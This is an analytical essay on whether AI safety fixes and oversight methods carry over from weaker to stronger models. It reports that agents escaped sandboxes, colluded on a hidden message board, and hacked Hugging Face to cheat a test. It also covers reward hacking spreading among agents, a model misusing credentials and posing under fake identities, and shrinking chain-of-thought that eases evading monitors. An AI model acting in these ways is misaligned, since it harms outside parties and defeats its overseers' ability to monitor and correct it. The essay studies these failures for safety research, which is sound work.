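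The stage between the restricted release and the public one was also short, at about two months. At the current rate, time horizons would grow by about half in that time. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out how quickly Anthropic went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version. Anthropic may have learned fast, or it may have accepted more risk than it had at first. The dates alone do not show which.

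It had reasons to hurry. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that by mid-May, outside tests suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos Preview at finding flaws and writing exploits, and large companies and governments were urgently seeking access to such models. Epoch AI later concluded that the version of Mythos Preview used by Anthropic's partners was much better than the standard GPT-5.5 at writing exploits. Some earlier comparisons had used a weaker version of Mythos Preview, or tests too easy to show the difference.

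On Epoch AI's central estimates, Anthropic's Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by about four months of ordinary progress. Restricting a model protects the public only until a competitor releases a similar one without restrictions. Anthropic therefore had perhaps four months to learn from the restricted stage, and possibly much less, because the estimates have wide error ranges.

Restricting outsiders also doesn't limit a company's own use. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. Use at the 90th percentile more than doubled over the same month, to $23,000 a day. Increases like these can come from many researchers each handing over a little more work, without anyone deciding that the company is ready for the next stage. Rodriguez warns that when this work includes building the next model, each round leaves less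 time to check a new model before it starts helping to build its successor.

Pachocki proposes that companies agree not to train models below a certain loss until they have reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. If they all kept to the agreement, no company would have to fear falling behind by waiting, and the next step in capability would come when people were ready for it.

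In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. But he pointed out that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A limit on loss alone could therefore miss large gains in capability. Mowshowitz notes that in OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in loss, although they came out almost three years apart and OpenAI's models learned to reason through much harder problems in between.

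## Do fixes made on weaker models hold on stronger ones?

A slower pace would give developers more time to learn from each model, but the extra time helps little if the lessons don't apply to the next one. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI went through several rounds of failure and repair. Some of its fixes seem to have worked on a more capable model, but another failed on the day OpenAI finished it.

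### A repair tested on the model that failed

The long-running model that left its sandbox to publish on GitHub had also disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. OpenAI replayed the model's earlier failures with new safeguards, but does not report how many more bad actions the safeguards caught. The old and new safeguards did not always face the same behaviour, because the model's choices are partly random and OpenAI could not reconstruct every situation exactly.

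In one case that the safeguards missed and OpenAI rated as minor, the model explored other computers for no good reason and tried but failed to get into some that belonged to other employees. In another such case, it issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop. The command did no harm only because it happened to time out, so the low rating describes the outcome better than the model's behavior.

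Later use provides better evidence. When OpenAI improved the model's results on the new tests, its behaviour in real work improved too. The old tests had failed to predict that behaviour. Several weeks after restoring limited access, the company had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards.

This is how gradualists expect learning to work. A restricted release exposed a failure while the harm was small, and people found causes and corrected them. But they could not take back the method the model had published. OpenAI quickly closed the submission on GitHub, but other competitors had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cite the method, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The method was a useful training recipe, so nobody suffered, but closing the submission would have come too late if the model had published something dangerous.

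The same case also supports the pessimists, because earlier models had given no warning. They stayed in their sandbox, partly because they gave up before finding a way out, and observers couldn't distinguish this lack of persistence from obedience until a more persistent model came along. OpenAI therefore never had a partial escape to practise on. The first escape it describes was complete, and it was mild because of what the model did once it was out.

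People had predicted this kind of failure without seeing it in weaker systems. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, calls the episode both a total victory and a total defeat for LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed AI risk, because everything was going as predicted. But a developer can't work out which obstacle to test from a general prediction that capable agents will work around obstacles, and OpenAI's tests missed this one.

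OpenAI repaired and retested a single model. To learn whether a fix transfers, we have to look at other models and other settings.

### The Hugging Face incident

The next evidence came within weeks, from different agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what agents did in July during ExploitGym, a test in which they have to break into a particular piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They also took control of a group of computers at OpenAI. Most of the activity came from an internal research model comparable in scale to the already released GPT-5.6 Sol.

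OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents were trying to cheat on their test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Many agents had already found the right answer illegitimately, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had found it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check their methods, so the attack gained them nothing.

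Reward hacking was an old problem by then, and OpenAI had invested heavily in finding and correcting individual hacks. This work had not produced a model that stopped looking for them. OpenAI later analyzed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that complex cheating, such as searching for hidden files or probing the limits of tools, had become more common as the run went on, and that training had reinforced it.

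OpenAI also had a milder version of the incident to learn from. Agents had been leaving messages for one another during training since May, and on 4 July their activity crashed a shared internal service. OpenAI blocked a route they had used, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the service by 8 July. The same day, agents regained internet access and set up a new message board. The repair fixed specific weaknesses, but many agents still had tasks they couldn't solve and strongly tended to keep trying. The people who made the repair also didn't know how much the agents had been communicating.

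Other fixes might have worked if OpenAI had used them. It already monitored the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts, for most of its internal coding agents and many of its training runs, but not for these tests. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This may overstate how well the monitors available in July would have worked, because OpenAI made the estimate after studying the incident and used hindsight to improve the monitoring in its investigation. In a new test of whether models attack surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym, OpenAI also found that the instructions and software around the public version of ChatGPT could reduce such attacks more than a hundredfold.

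One boundary from training did hold. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) reports that the agents refrained from social engineering (manipulating people into giving access or information). One agent suggested sending a polite email to a dataset's owner, flagged an ethical concern and asked the others to agree or object. The reply was not to send it. Meanwhile, other agents on the board were breaking into a company's servers.

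A person who refuses to trick an employee into handing over a password would normally also refuse to steal it, but most of the agents did not extend the lesson to stealing. They seem to have learned a rule about one kind of act without learning the reason for it. Pachocki explains that rewarding good behaviour during training works well on average but can be brittle, because it depends on which situations the training covered and how the model generalises from them.

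A few agents applied the broader lesson. Some called the attack unethical and left, and some took destructive action of their own to stop a transfer of private data. But METR found that by the afternoon of 11 July, the vast majority of the agents then active on the board had joined the attack, many after recognising that it was outside their task.

### GPT-6 Astra

After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, isolated its systems more strictly and extended its monitoring. It also began rewarding models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, and training them to distrust instructions from agents that had no authority over them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the incident did not involve its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, but that lessons from the incident shaped Astra's safeguards. Astra is considerably better at hacking than GPT-5.6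 Sol, so it tests whether good behaviour can improve while a dangerous ability grows.

The table compares the two models on tests from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which accompanied the release on 3 September.

| What the test counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted outcomes in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with written rules on when to ask the user first | 8.0% | 3.0% |
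| Attempts to get round a refusal by an automated reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Attempts to get round a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks on decoys during the hardest ExploitGym tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Obeying improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Severe misbehaviour in simulated coding work at OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The office tests gave each model control of applications such as email, web browsers and sales software. They included ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but every task had a safe solution. Astra's rate of unwanted outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases and leaks of private data, was less than a fifth of GPT-5.6 Sol's. By default, however, users get a version that also has written rules about when to ask permission. With those rules, the rate was 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.0% for Astra, a smaller improvement. The rules more than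 halved GPT-5.6 Sol's rate but made little difference to Astra's, and they did not reduce Astra's leaks of private data. OpenAI revised some of its alignment tests on 22 September, so figures from later versions may differ.

The decoy test is the most relevant to whether fixes transfer, because OpenAI designed it after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second copy of the answer, as a decoy, in nearby infrastructure that the agent had no permission to attack. Astra never attacked the decoys, and it solved 1.3% of the tasks legitimately. This result would be weak evidence of transfer if OpenAI had trained Astra on imitations of the incident, since the model might have learned to avoid only that specific situation.

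On 9 September OpenAI clarified that it had not built training exercises to target the decoy test or reproduce the incident. Training had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions on other tasks, and the test measured whether the model would also avoid them when given an unfamiliar opportunity. OpenAI had built the tests with the automated reviewer and the access barriers only after Astra's training was complete. These details make the results better evidence of transfer. OpenAI also warned that finding no failures on these tests does not make the model reliable elsewhere. The decoy test, for example, used only two planted services and one unusual kind of task.

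The simulation of coding work is closer to ordinary use. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding tool, and had each model produce a new final turn while another AI simulated the results of its actions. The simulation was fairly convincing: an AI judge asked to pick the real session from a pair chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time. Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This improvement is smaller than on tests that resemble the incident, where the rate fell to zero.

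Some of Astra's remaining failures had also been seen before. In one session, when a user asked it to find out why notifications were arriving twice, Astra took a secret key from a running service without asking and used it to read workplace messages. The long-running model had also used a credential in a way nobody had approved. Astra's overall behaviour had improved, but it was flagged more often than GPT-5.6 Sol for searching for credentials.

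The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in a different simulation, with difficult hacking challenges and internet access that seemed accidental. When Astra was not told whether the internet was off limits, it attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts, or 12%. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. In OpenAI's fairly similar hacking test, Astra had left the decoys alone although nobody had told it that they were off limits, so its respect for an unstated boundary did not hold across both tests.

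In the institute's simulation, Astra sometimes used fake identities to deceive software developers. Manipulating people was the one thing OpenAI's agents had avoided in July, so even that boundary may not hold across models and settings. Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and the institute does not yet know how much this affected its behavior.

The same uncertainty applies to Astra's good results. In an Apollo Research task that gave models the chance to falsify data, Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra often wrote that it was being tested, and Apollo had only three days with it, so Apollo doesn't treat the low rates as substantial evidence either way. The AI news publication Transformer reports concerns that the model might be pretending to behave well to pass the tests.

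Even if the improvement is real, it is hard to say which fix produced it. OpenAI changed many things between the two models, including the early training data and how it graded reinforcement learning, and some of this work began long before July. A clean test of whether a fix carries over would compare two versions of a stronger model, one trained with a fix developed on a weaker model and one trained without it. OpenAI has published no such comparison for Astra.

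It is also unclear how long the safeguards held. The security vendor PointGuard AI reports in *OpenAI's Own AI Agent Swarm Autonomously Hacks Hugging Face Infrastructure* that a second sandbox escape on 20 September led OpenAI to temporarily stop running its most capable models. If so, the fixes made after July did not prevent another escape within three months.

### A failure that appears only in company

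In most of OpenAI's tests, one agent works alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied what happens when agents can see each other's work. Its 17 experiments used about 20,000 agents running on released models. Each agent received a programming problem with several tests, one of which was wrong, so correct code would always fail it. Agents were told not to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at particular ones, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway.

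In the first experiment, which used GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of their teammates' submissions. The record labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

A third of the agents had cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of the lone agents who read the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record without it. A mild statement about grading was enough to weaken an explicit rule, even without a bad example.

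Another experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record. Every agent in that experiment could see the sentence about acceptance, which helps explain GPT-5.6 Luna's high starting rate.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |

Although GPT-4.1 is much older than the other two, the newer models were not consistently better at resisting a bad example. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat, so copying a cheat is not inevitable. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so how the models rank may depend on the setting.

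Catching a cheat only partly stopped other agents from copying it. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record cheated anyway. Agents can still learn how to cheat from a rejected attempt. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came before the system accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if nobody had labelled the cheat, and 82% did if the system had already accepted it.

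Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each network had one planted cheater and no labels, and agents could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

A low rate of cheating in single agents can be misleading about how a group of them will behave. Suppose a developer retrains a model until it cheats in only 1% of runs when it works alone. If 16 such agents work independently, there is about a 15% chance that at least one of them cheats, and with 256 agents the chance is about 92%. If the others can see that agent's work and the system accepts it, far more than 1% may end up cheating.

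The spread had limits. Agents who had seen a cheat accepted were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70% versus 32%), but the difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents who went on to a second problem cheated on it. All the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat.

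OpenAI's agents behaved similarly during the Hugging Face incident. Redwood Research quotes one that recognised the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it." Redwood suggests that training agents to work in teams may teach them to go along with their peers even when the peers misbehave. OpenAI likewise believes that the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of such training. If they are right, the failure came from teaching agents a useful new ability, working in teams, and practice with solitary agents would not have revealed it.

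Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* is more cautious about how much the agents influenced one another. An agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the agents that joined may have needed little persuasion. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because the researcher chose which agents saw a cheat. They support the view that bad examples can spread misbehaviour, but they can't show how much of the July attack was caused by such examples.

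Astra's refusal to obey instructions on a message board suggests that training can reduce this danger. But the messages in OpenAI's test came from strangers. In internal use, the company had also noticed agents contacting other agents that worked for the same user, but none of the tests it published with Astra measured this.

### Why some fixes lasted

The fix that failed fastest was closing particular openings in a shared service. This didn't change the agents' reasons for looking for openings, and capable agents soon found others. Training against unauthorised actions across many tasks seems to have done better, since Astra left the decoys alone without having been trained on them. But the UK institute found that this training still left gaps. An explicit instruction could mostly close them, though developers can write such instructions only for dangers they have thought of.

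Fixes also seem to last better when developers can safely produce many examples of a failure. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in a web page or document to make an agent act against its user. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker that invents a wide variety of these instructions. When Gray Swan tried 1,810 attacks from its own collection, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra, including its safeguards, and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers can practise freely against prompt injection because a successful attack in a test harms nobody, but they can't collect real examples of an AI that is able to take over.

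Monitoring and restricted access don't depend on a model having learned the intended behaviour, so developers can apply them to a new model without knowing how well its training generalised. OpenAI first built its whole-session monitor for the long-running model and now monitors all of Astra's work with tools, inside and outside the company. But these methods work only where people use them, as the unmonitored tests in July showed. Monitoring also depends on a model's reasoning and actions remaining informative, and Astra's reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did about theirs.

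Pachocki writes that there is no satisfactory theory of how models generalise, and that people are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Developers therefore can't predict which lessons a stronger model will extend to new situations. They have to build the model and test it, and in a critical try the test could be fatal.

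## Do oversight methods keep working as models improve?

Developers who test a new model need to see what it is doing and judge whether that is acceptable. They worked out their methods for this on weaker models, so the methods, like the fixes, have to transfer to stronger ones. One of the most useful methods already works less well than it did.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Chain-of-thought monitoring began with early reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) showed that GPT-4o could detect o3-mini's reward hacking on coding tasks by reading this text. This could work far better than monitoring only o3-mini's actions and outputs. GPT-4o is the weaker model, so a less capable overseer could monitor a more capable system as long as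 the system wrote its plans down.

There were technical reasons to expect later systems to keep writing out their reasoning. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, so when a problem needs more, the model has to write down intermediate steps and build on them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) added that models usually failed to keep information out of their reasoning even when told to.

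OpenAI trains its models on the results of their reasoning but avoids rewarding or penalising the reasoning itself. Pachocki explains that leaving a bad plan out of the chain of thought therefore doesn't directly increase a model's reward. This is a way round Wentworth's worry that penalising the faults people see favours hidden ones. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the chain of thought from users, mainly to avoid later pressure to train the reasoning to look acceptable.

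Supporters of the method acknowledged its limits. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, called it promising but said it would let some misbehaviour through. Guan, Wang and colleagues warned in *Monitoring Monitorability* that different training methods or larger models might weaken it. But the early evidence was encouraging. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that the leading models among 13 reasoning models tested followed instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, only 0.1% to 15.4% of the time.

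### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

Six months later, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reported "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors could judge the model's behavior from its chain of thought. OpenAI used Guan and colleagues' tests, in which Astra does a task and a second model, the monitor, then answers a question about what Astra did. For example, researchers slip a hint into a problem and ask the monitor whether the hint changed Astra's answer. The score rewards correctly clearing cases as well as correctly flagging them, so a monitor can't do well by flagging everything.

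Monitors given only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most reasoning lengths. So did monitors given both the reasoning and the actions, which is how OpenAI monitors Astra in practice. Monitors given only the actions did better on Astra. OpenAI thinks that many highly destructive actions could be recognised without the reasoning, but subtler misbehaviour can look just like an honest mistake.

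Much of the decline came from Astra's reasoning being shorter, and more often empty or nearly so. When Astra reasoned at length, the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol mostly disappeared, though not on every kind of task. Adding a patient's opinion to one set of health questions shifted Astra's answers, but Astra justified them in its reasoning as if the opinion had played no part.

OpenAI also repeated its March test of whether models can control how they write their reasoning when instructed to. This ability is an indirect warning sign, because text that a model can easily reshape is weaker evidence of how it reached its answer. Among chains of thought of similar length, GPT-5.5 followed the instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. The UK AI Security Institute ran its own version and measured 93% for Astra and 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

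The institute then measured how well the models do mathematics without writing any reasoning. Half the time, GPT-5.6 Sol could solve competition problems that take a person 3.6 minutes, and Astra could solve ones that take 30.9 minutes. Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. If the figure is roughly right, Astra can do a fair amount of work that leaves no reasoning for a monitor to read. But when OpenAI gave Astra longer problems that did require written reasoning, a monitor that saw everything always noticed the mathematics.

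One reassuring trend in weaker models did not carry over to Astra, a stronger one. In March, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning made models less able to control their reasoning. In one small open model, that ability fell by more than a factor of ten during training. In Astra, it rose during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI does not yet know why.

Pachocki gives three causes for the wider decline:

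- Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, which blurs the line between the text they train and the text they leave alone.
- Models have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at changing it.
- Better pretraining has made models much more capable even when they write no reasoning at all.

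The last two causes are improvements in ability, so they are likely to get stronger as models improve. But some of the decline may reflect choices that companies could make differently. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that a later OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra also pointed to model design, training methods and efforts to save computing power. A fairly small model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes little. The smaller model is easier to monitor but costs more to run. The study's findings are compatible with the system card, which ruled out design changes only as a cause of Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

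The way this decline was discovered gives gradualists some support. OpenAI had proposed the March test as an early warning, and it revealed the decline while monitors still caught a good deal and before everything depended on them. The model also behaved better than its predecessor on most tests. But a warning is less useful without a replacement method. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the results show the need for ways to audit a model that don't rely on its chain of thought. The company is working on monitors that read a model's internal activity and on training that would make reasoning easier to follow, but it admits real uncertainty about whether these will be enough.

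The decline has since continued. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra could evade chain-of-thought monitoring more easily than GPT-6 Astra could in some tests.

This could also make it harder to learn from other small failures, because developers would see less of why a model misbehaved. OpenAI has used chains of thought to find out how its models apply what they learned in training to new situations. Pachocki thinks that being able to check an alignment method is arguably even more important than the method itself.

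### Letting a weaker model teach a stronger one

When GPT-4o monitored o3-mini, a weaker model was overseeing a stronger one. Scalable oversight refers to methods that aim to let people, or AI systems they already trust, supervise systems more capable than themselves. Many plans for superintelligence depend on these methods, because each generation of models would help oversee the next.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found a way to study the problem before superhuman models existed. They let a small model stand in for the human supervisor and a large one for the superhuman system. The experiment has three steps:

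1. Researchers train the small model on correct answers and measure its score, the weak performance.
2. The small model labels new examples, with some mistakes, and researchers train the large model on those labels. Its score is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. Researchers train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done. This score is the strong ceiling.

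The result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes as:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Suppose the small model gets 60% of questions right, the large model gets 75% after learning from it, and the ceiling is 90%. The large model has recovered 15 of a possible 30 points, so the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the large model did no better than the small one, and a PGR of 1 means it reached the ceiling despite the small model's mistakes.

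A student model can outperform its teacher because it may have already learned the task in pretraining, so the teacher's labels only have to show which task to do. But the student might also learn to copy the teacher's mistakes, since the training rewards matching those labels. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models on language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when they added a training term that encouraged GPT-4 to be confident in its own answers, even where the teacher disagreed.

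The method did poorly on a task closer to alignment, predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer. Burns and colleagues also gave two reasons why the real problem might be harder. Pretraining data is full of human-level work, so a large model has already seen examples of what it needs to do, but nobody has written down examples of superhuman work. A superhuman model will probably also be very good at predicting what people would say, which makes it easier for the model to learn to copy their mistakes.

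Later work found that the size of the gap between teacher and student matters. In a test with images, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that the student recovered much of the gap when the teacher was nearly as good as the student could be, and steadily less as the teacher fell further behind. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reached a similar conclusion mathematically. It traced the main limits to the teacher's quality and to what the training rewards, and showed that a strong model trained too long on weak labels starts to learn their errors. Both results favour small steps in capability from one generation to the next.

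### AI systems that work on the problem themselves

In April 2026 Anthropic gave the same problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed ideas for raising the PGR, ran experiments and shared their findings (*Automated Alignment Researchers*, 2026). The teacher had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the student had four billion. Two human researchers had spent seven days on earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The Claude agents reached 0.97 after five days and about $18,000.

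The agents' best method also worked on new kinds of task, with a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. Another good method worked on mathematics but made the results on code worse. Anthropic then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using its production training systems. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried only one idea, and they suspect in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they failed to draw enough information out of the larger model. They also say the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on.

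The agents' success depended on a server that compared each attempt with the correct answers and returned a score, with no limit on the number of attempts. Developers won't have such a server for superhuman work, because calculating a PGR requires correct answers. If they had those answers, they could train on them and wouldn't need a weak teacher. Some agents cheated even with the server in place. On mathematics problems, one found that the most common answer was usually right, so it bypassed the teacher and had the student choose that answer. The researchers caught and disqualified these attempts.

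*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported a more practical test in August. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including flattery, deception and reward hacking. The best methods closed between 26% (flattery) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score. The researchers then applied each method to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times the size, and all ten behaviours still improved compared with the same larger model without the method.

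This is some of the clearest evidence that a fix found on a weaker model can work on a stronger one, though it covers only modest steps between models and faults that can be measured. The largest of these models had 14 billion parameters. Developers had to retrain each one, so the result shows that the fix can be reapplied to stronger models, but doesn't show that good behaviour persists without retraining as a model grows.

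### How far a chain of overseers can reach

If one step from a weaker overseer to a stronger system is manageable, developers might repeat it many times. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to work out how often such a chain would succeed. They treated oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a usually stronger opponent called Houdini, which tries to escape it. Each model gets a skill rating in each role, using the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating is *G* and Houdini's is *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is:

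$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(H-G)/400}}$$

The Guard has a 50% chance of winning when its rating equals Houdini's. That chance falls to 24% if Houdini is 200 points ahead, 9% at 400 points and 1% at 800.

The researchers had language models play four games. In one, villagers try to identify the secret killer among them. In the others, a judge decides which of two debaters is right, an auditor looks for a hidden flaw in a program, and a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company. The researchers then compared the models' skill at each game with their general ability, measured by a public ranking of chatbots.

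The effect of greater general ability depended on the game. In the debates, more capable models were better judges but no better at persuading a judge, which favors overseers. In the hidden-flaw game, greater ability helped the attacker more than the auditor, mainly because more capable models more often wrote flaws that worked. An oversight method may therefore become more or less effective as models improve, and developers would benefit from finding out which before they rely on it.

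Engels and colleagues assume a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. An example with invented numbers shows why several small steps can be more likely to succeed than one large one. Suppose the game gives the Guard a 400-point advantage when both sides have equal general ability, and people want to oversee a system 800 points above their first trusted model.

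| Number of steps | Size of each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 points | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 points | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 points | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 points | 85% | 27% |

Splitting the gap in ability into smaller steps makes each step more likely to succeed, but every extra step is another chance to fail, so eight steps do worse than four. Splitting helps only if the overseer has an advantage at equal ability. Without that advantage, a single step would succeed 1.0% of the time and two steps 0.8%.

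Gradual progress helps because it keeps the overseer close in capability to the system it oversees, but the risk of failure accumulates with each step. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that five steps all succeed is 0.9^5, or about 59%. After seven steps it is below half. To have a 90% chance of getting through five steps, developers would need each one to succeed about 98% of the time.

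Real steps are unlikely to be independent. If one hidden condition made all five succeed or fail together, the chain's chance of success would be 90%. But a slightly flawed system that passes its check might then check the next one badly, which could bring the chance below 59%. Engels and colleagues measured only single steps and recognise that errors in a real chain might compound or shrink.

In the study's four games, a chain of the best length would successfully oversee a system 400 points stronger 9.4% of the time in the escape game, 10.0% in the game with hidden flaws, 13.5% in the game with the killer and 51.7% in the debates. The debate figure is less impressive than it looks, since a judge who guessed would be right half the time. The games were simple, and the models were already available by early 2025 and had been told to play a part, so the percentages are weak evidence about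 today's systems. The method is more useful, because it shows what developers would have to measure before calling a chain safe. No company has published such measurements for its plan to oversee superintelligence.

### Handing alignment work to AI successors

Pachocki wants OpenAI to build an automated AI researcher and work through the alignment problem with it. As with Google DeepMind's bootstrapping, the hope is that people only have to align one system about as capable as they are, while they can still check its work, and that this system will help them align the next one.

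Automated researchers would also be cheap and numerous. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour to run each agent and $150 an hour for human researchers. On average, the agents overtook the best human ideas after six hours. The comparison was unequal because the 28 people who supplied those ideas could not test and improve them. But part of the agents' advantage is that they can try hundreds of ideas in the time a person takes to try a few. Anthropic suggests that this may make up for poorer judgement about which ideas are promising.

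The objection is that this method is untried and the difficulty of the problem is unknown. Suppose AI systems could do in one year the alignment work that would take human researchers ten. That year would be more than enough if the problem needed five years of human work, but far too little if it needed fifty. Nobody knows which is closer, and the same systems would probably speed up capabilities research too.

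The method's successes so far all come from problems with an automatic score, so it is untried on problems without one. Chen and colleagues chose scorable problems partly for safety, citing Bowkis and colleagues' argument that automated researchers can be dangerous on work that people find hard to judge, because their errors go unnoticed. One question that is hard to judge is whether a system would still behave well once it could take over. Anthropic warns that AI systems might eventually produce an "alien science" whose results people can't verify. An automated researcher could mislead people unintentionally, by being wrong about something that nobody else understands.

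Bad intentions would be harder to rule out in safety research than in most other work. OpenAI points out that if a model deliberately did poor safety research, its actions alone might not reveal whether it was unwilling or unable to do better. The model's chain of thought helps distinguish the two, but chains of thought are becoming less informative just as companies prepare to hand more of this research over to models.

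Supporters of the plan can reply that developers can build trust gradually, by giving an AI researcher problems whose answers only the developers know, then harder work as it succeeds. Wen and colleagues hope for a weak-to-strong method that works across many fields, which developers could use to train AI systems to judge research that has no automatic score. The failed trial on Claude Sonnet 4 shows that no such method exists yet, but it was a single early attempt.

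The objection is a reason not to rely on AI help arriving in time, but it is not a reason to refuse that help, since human researchers face the same unknown difficulty and work more slowly. A company can survive underestimating a problem if it waits for AI researchers to solve it before building the next model, but it may not survive if it builds the model expecting them to solve it.

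## How much does a safe test say about a dangerous situation?

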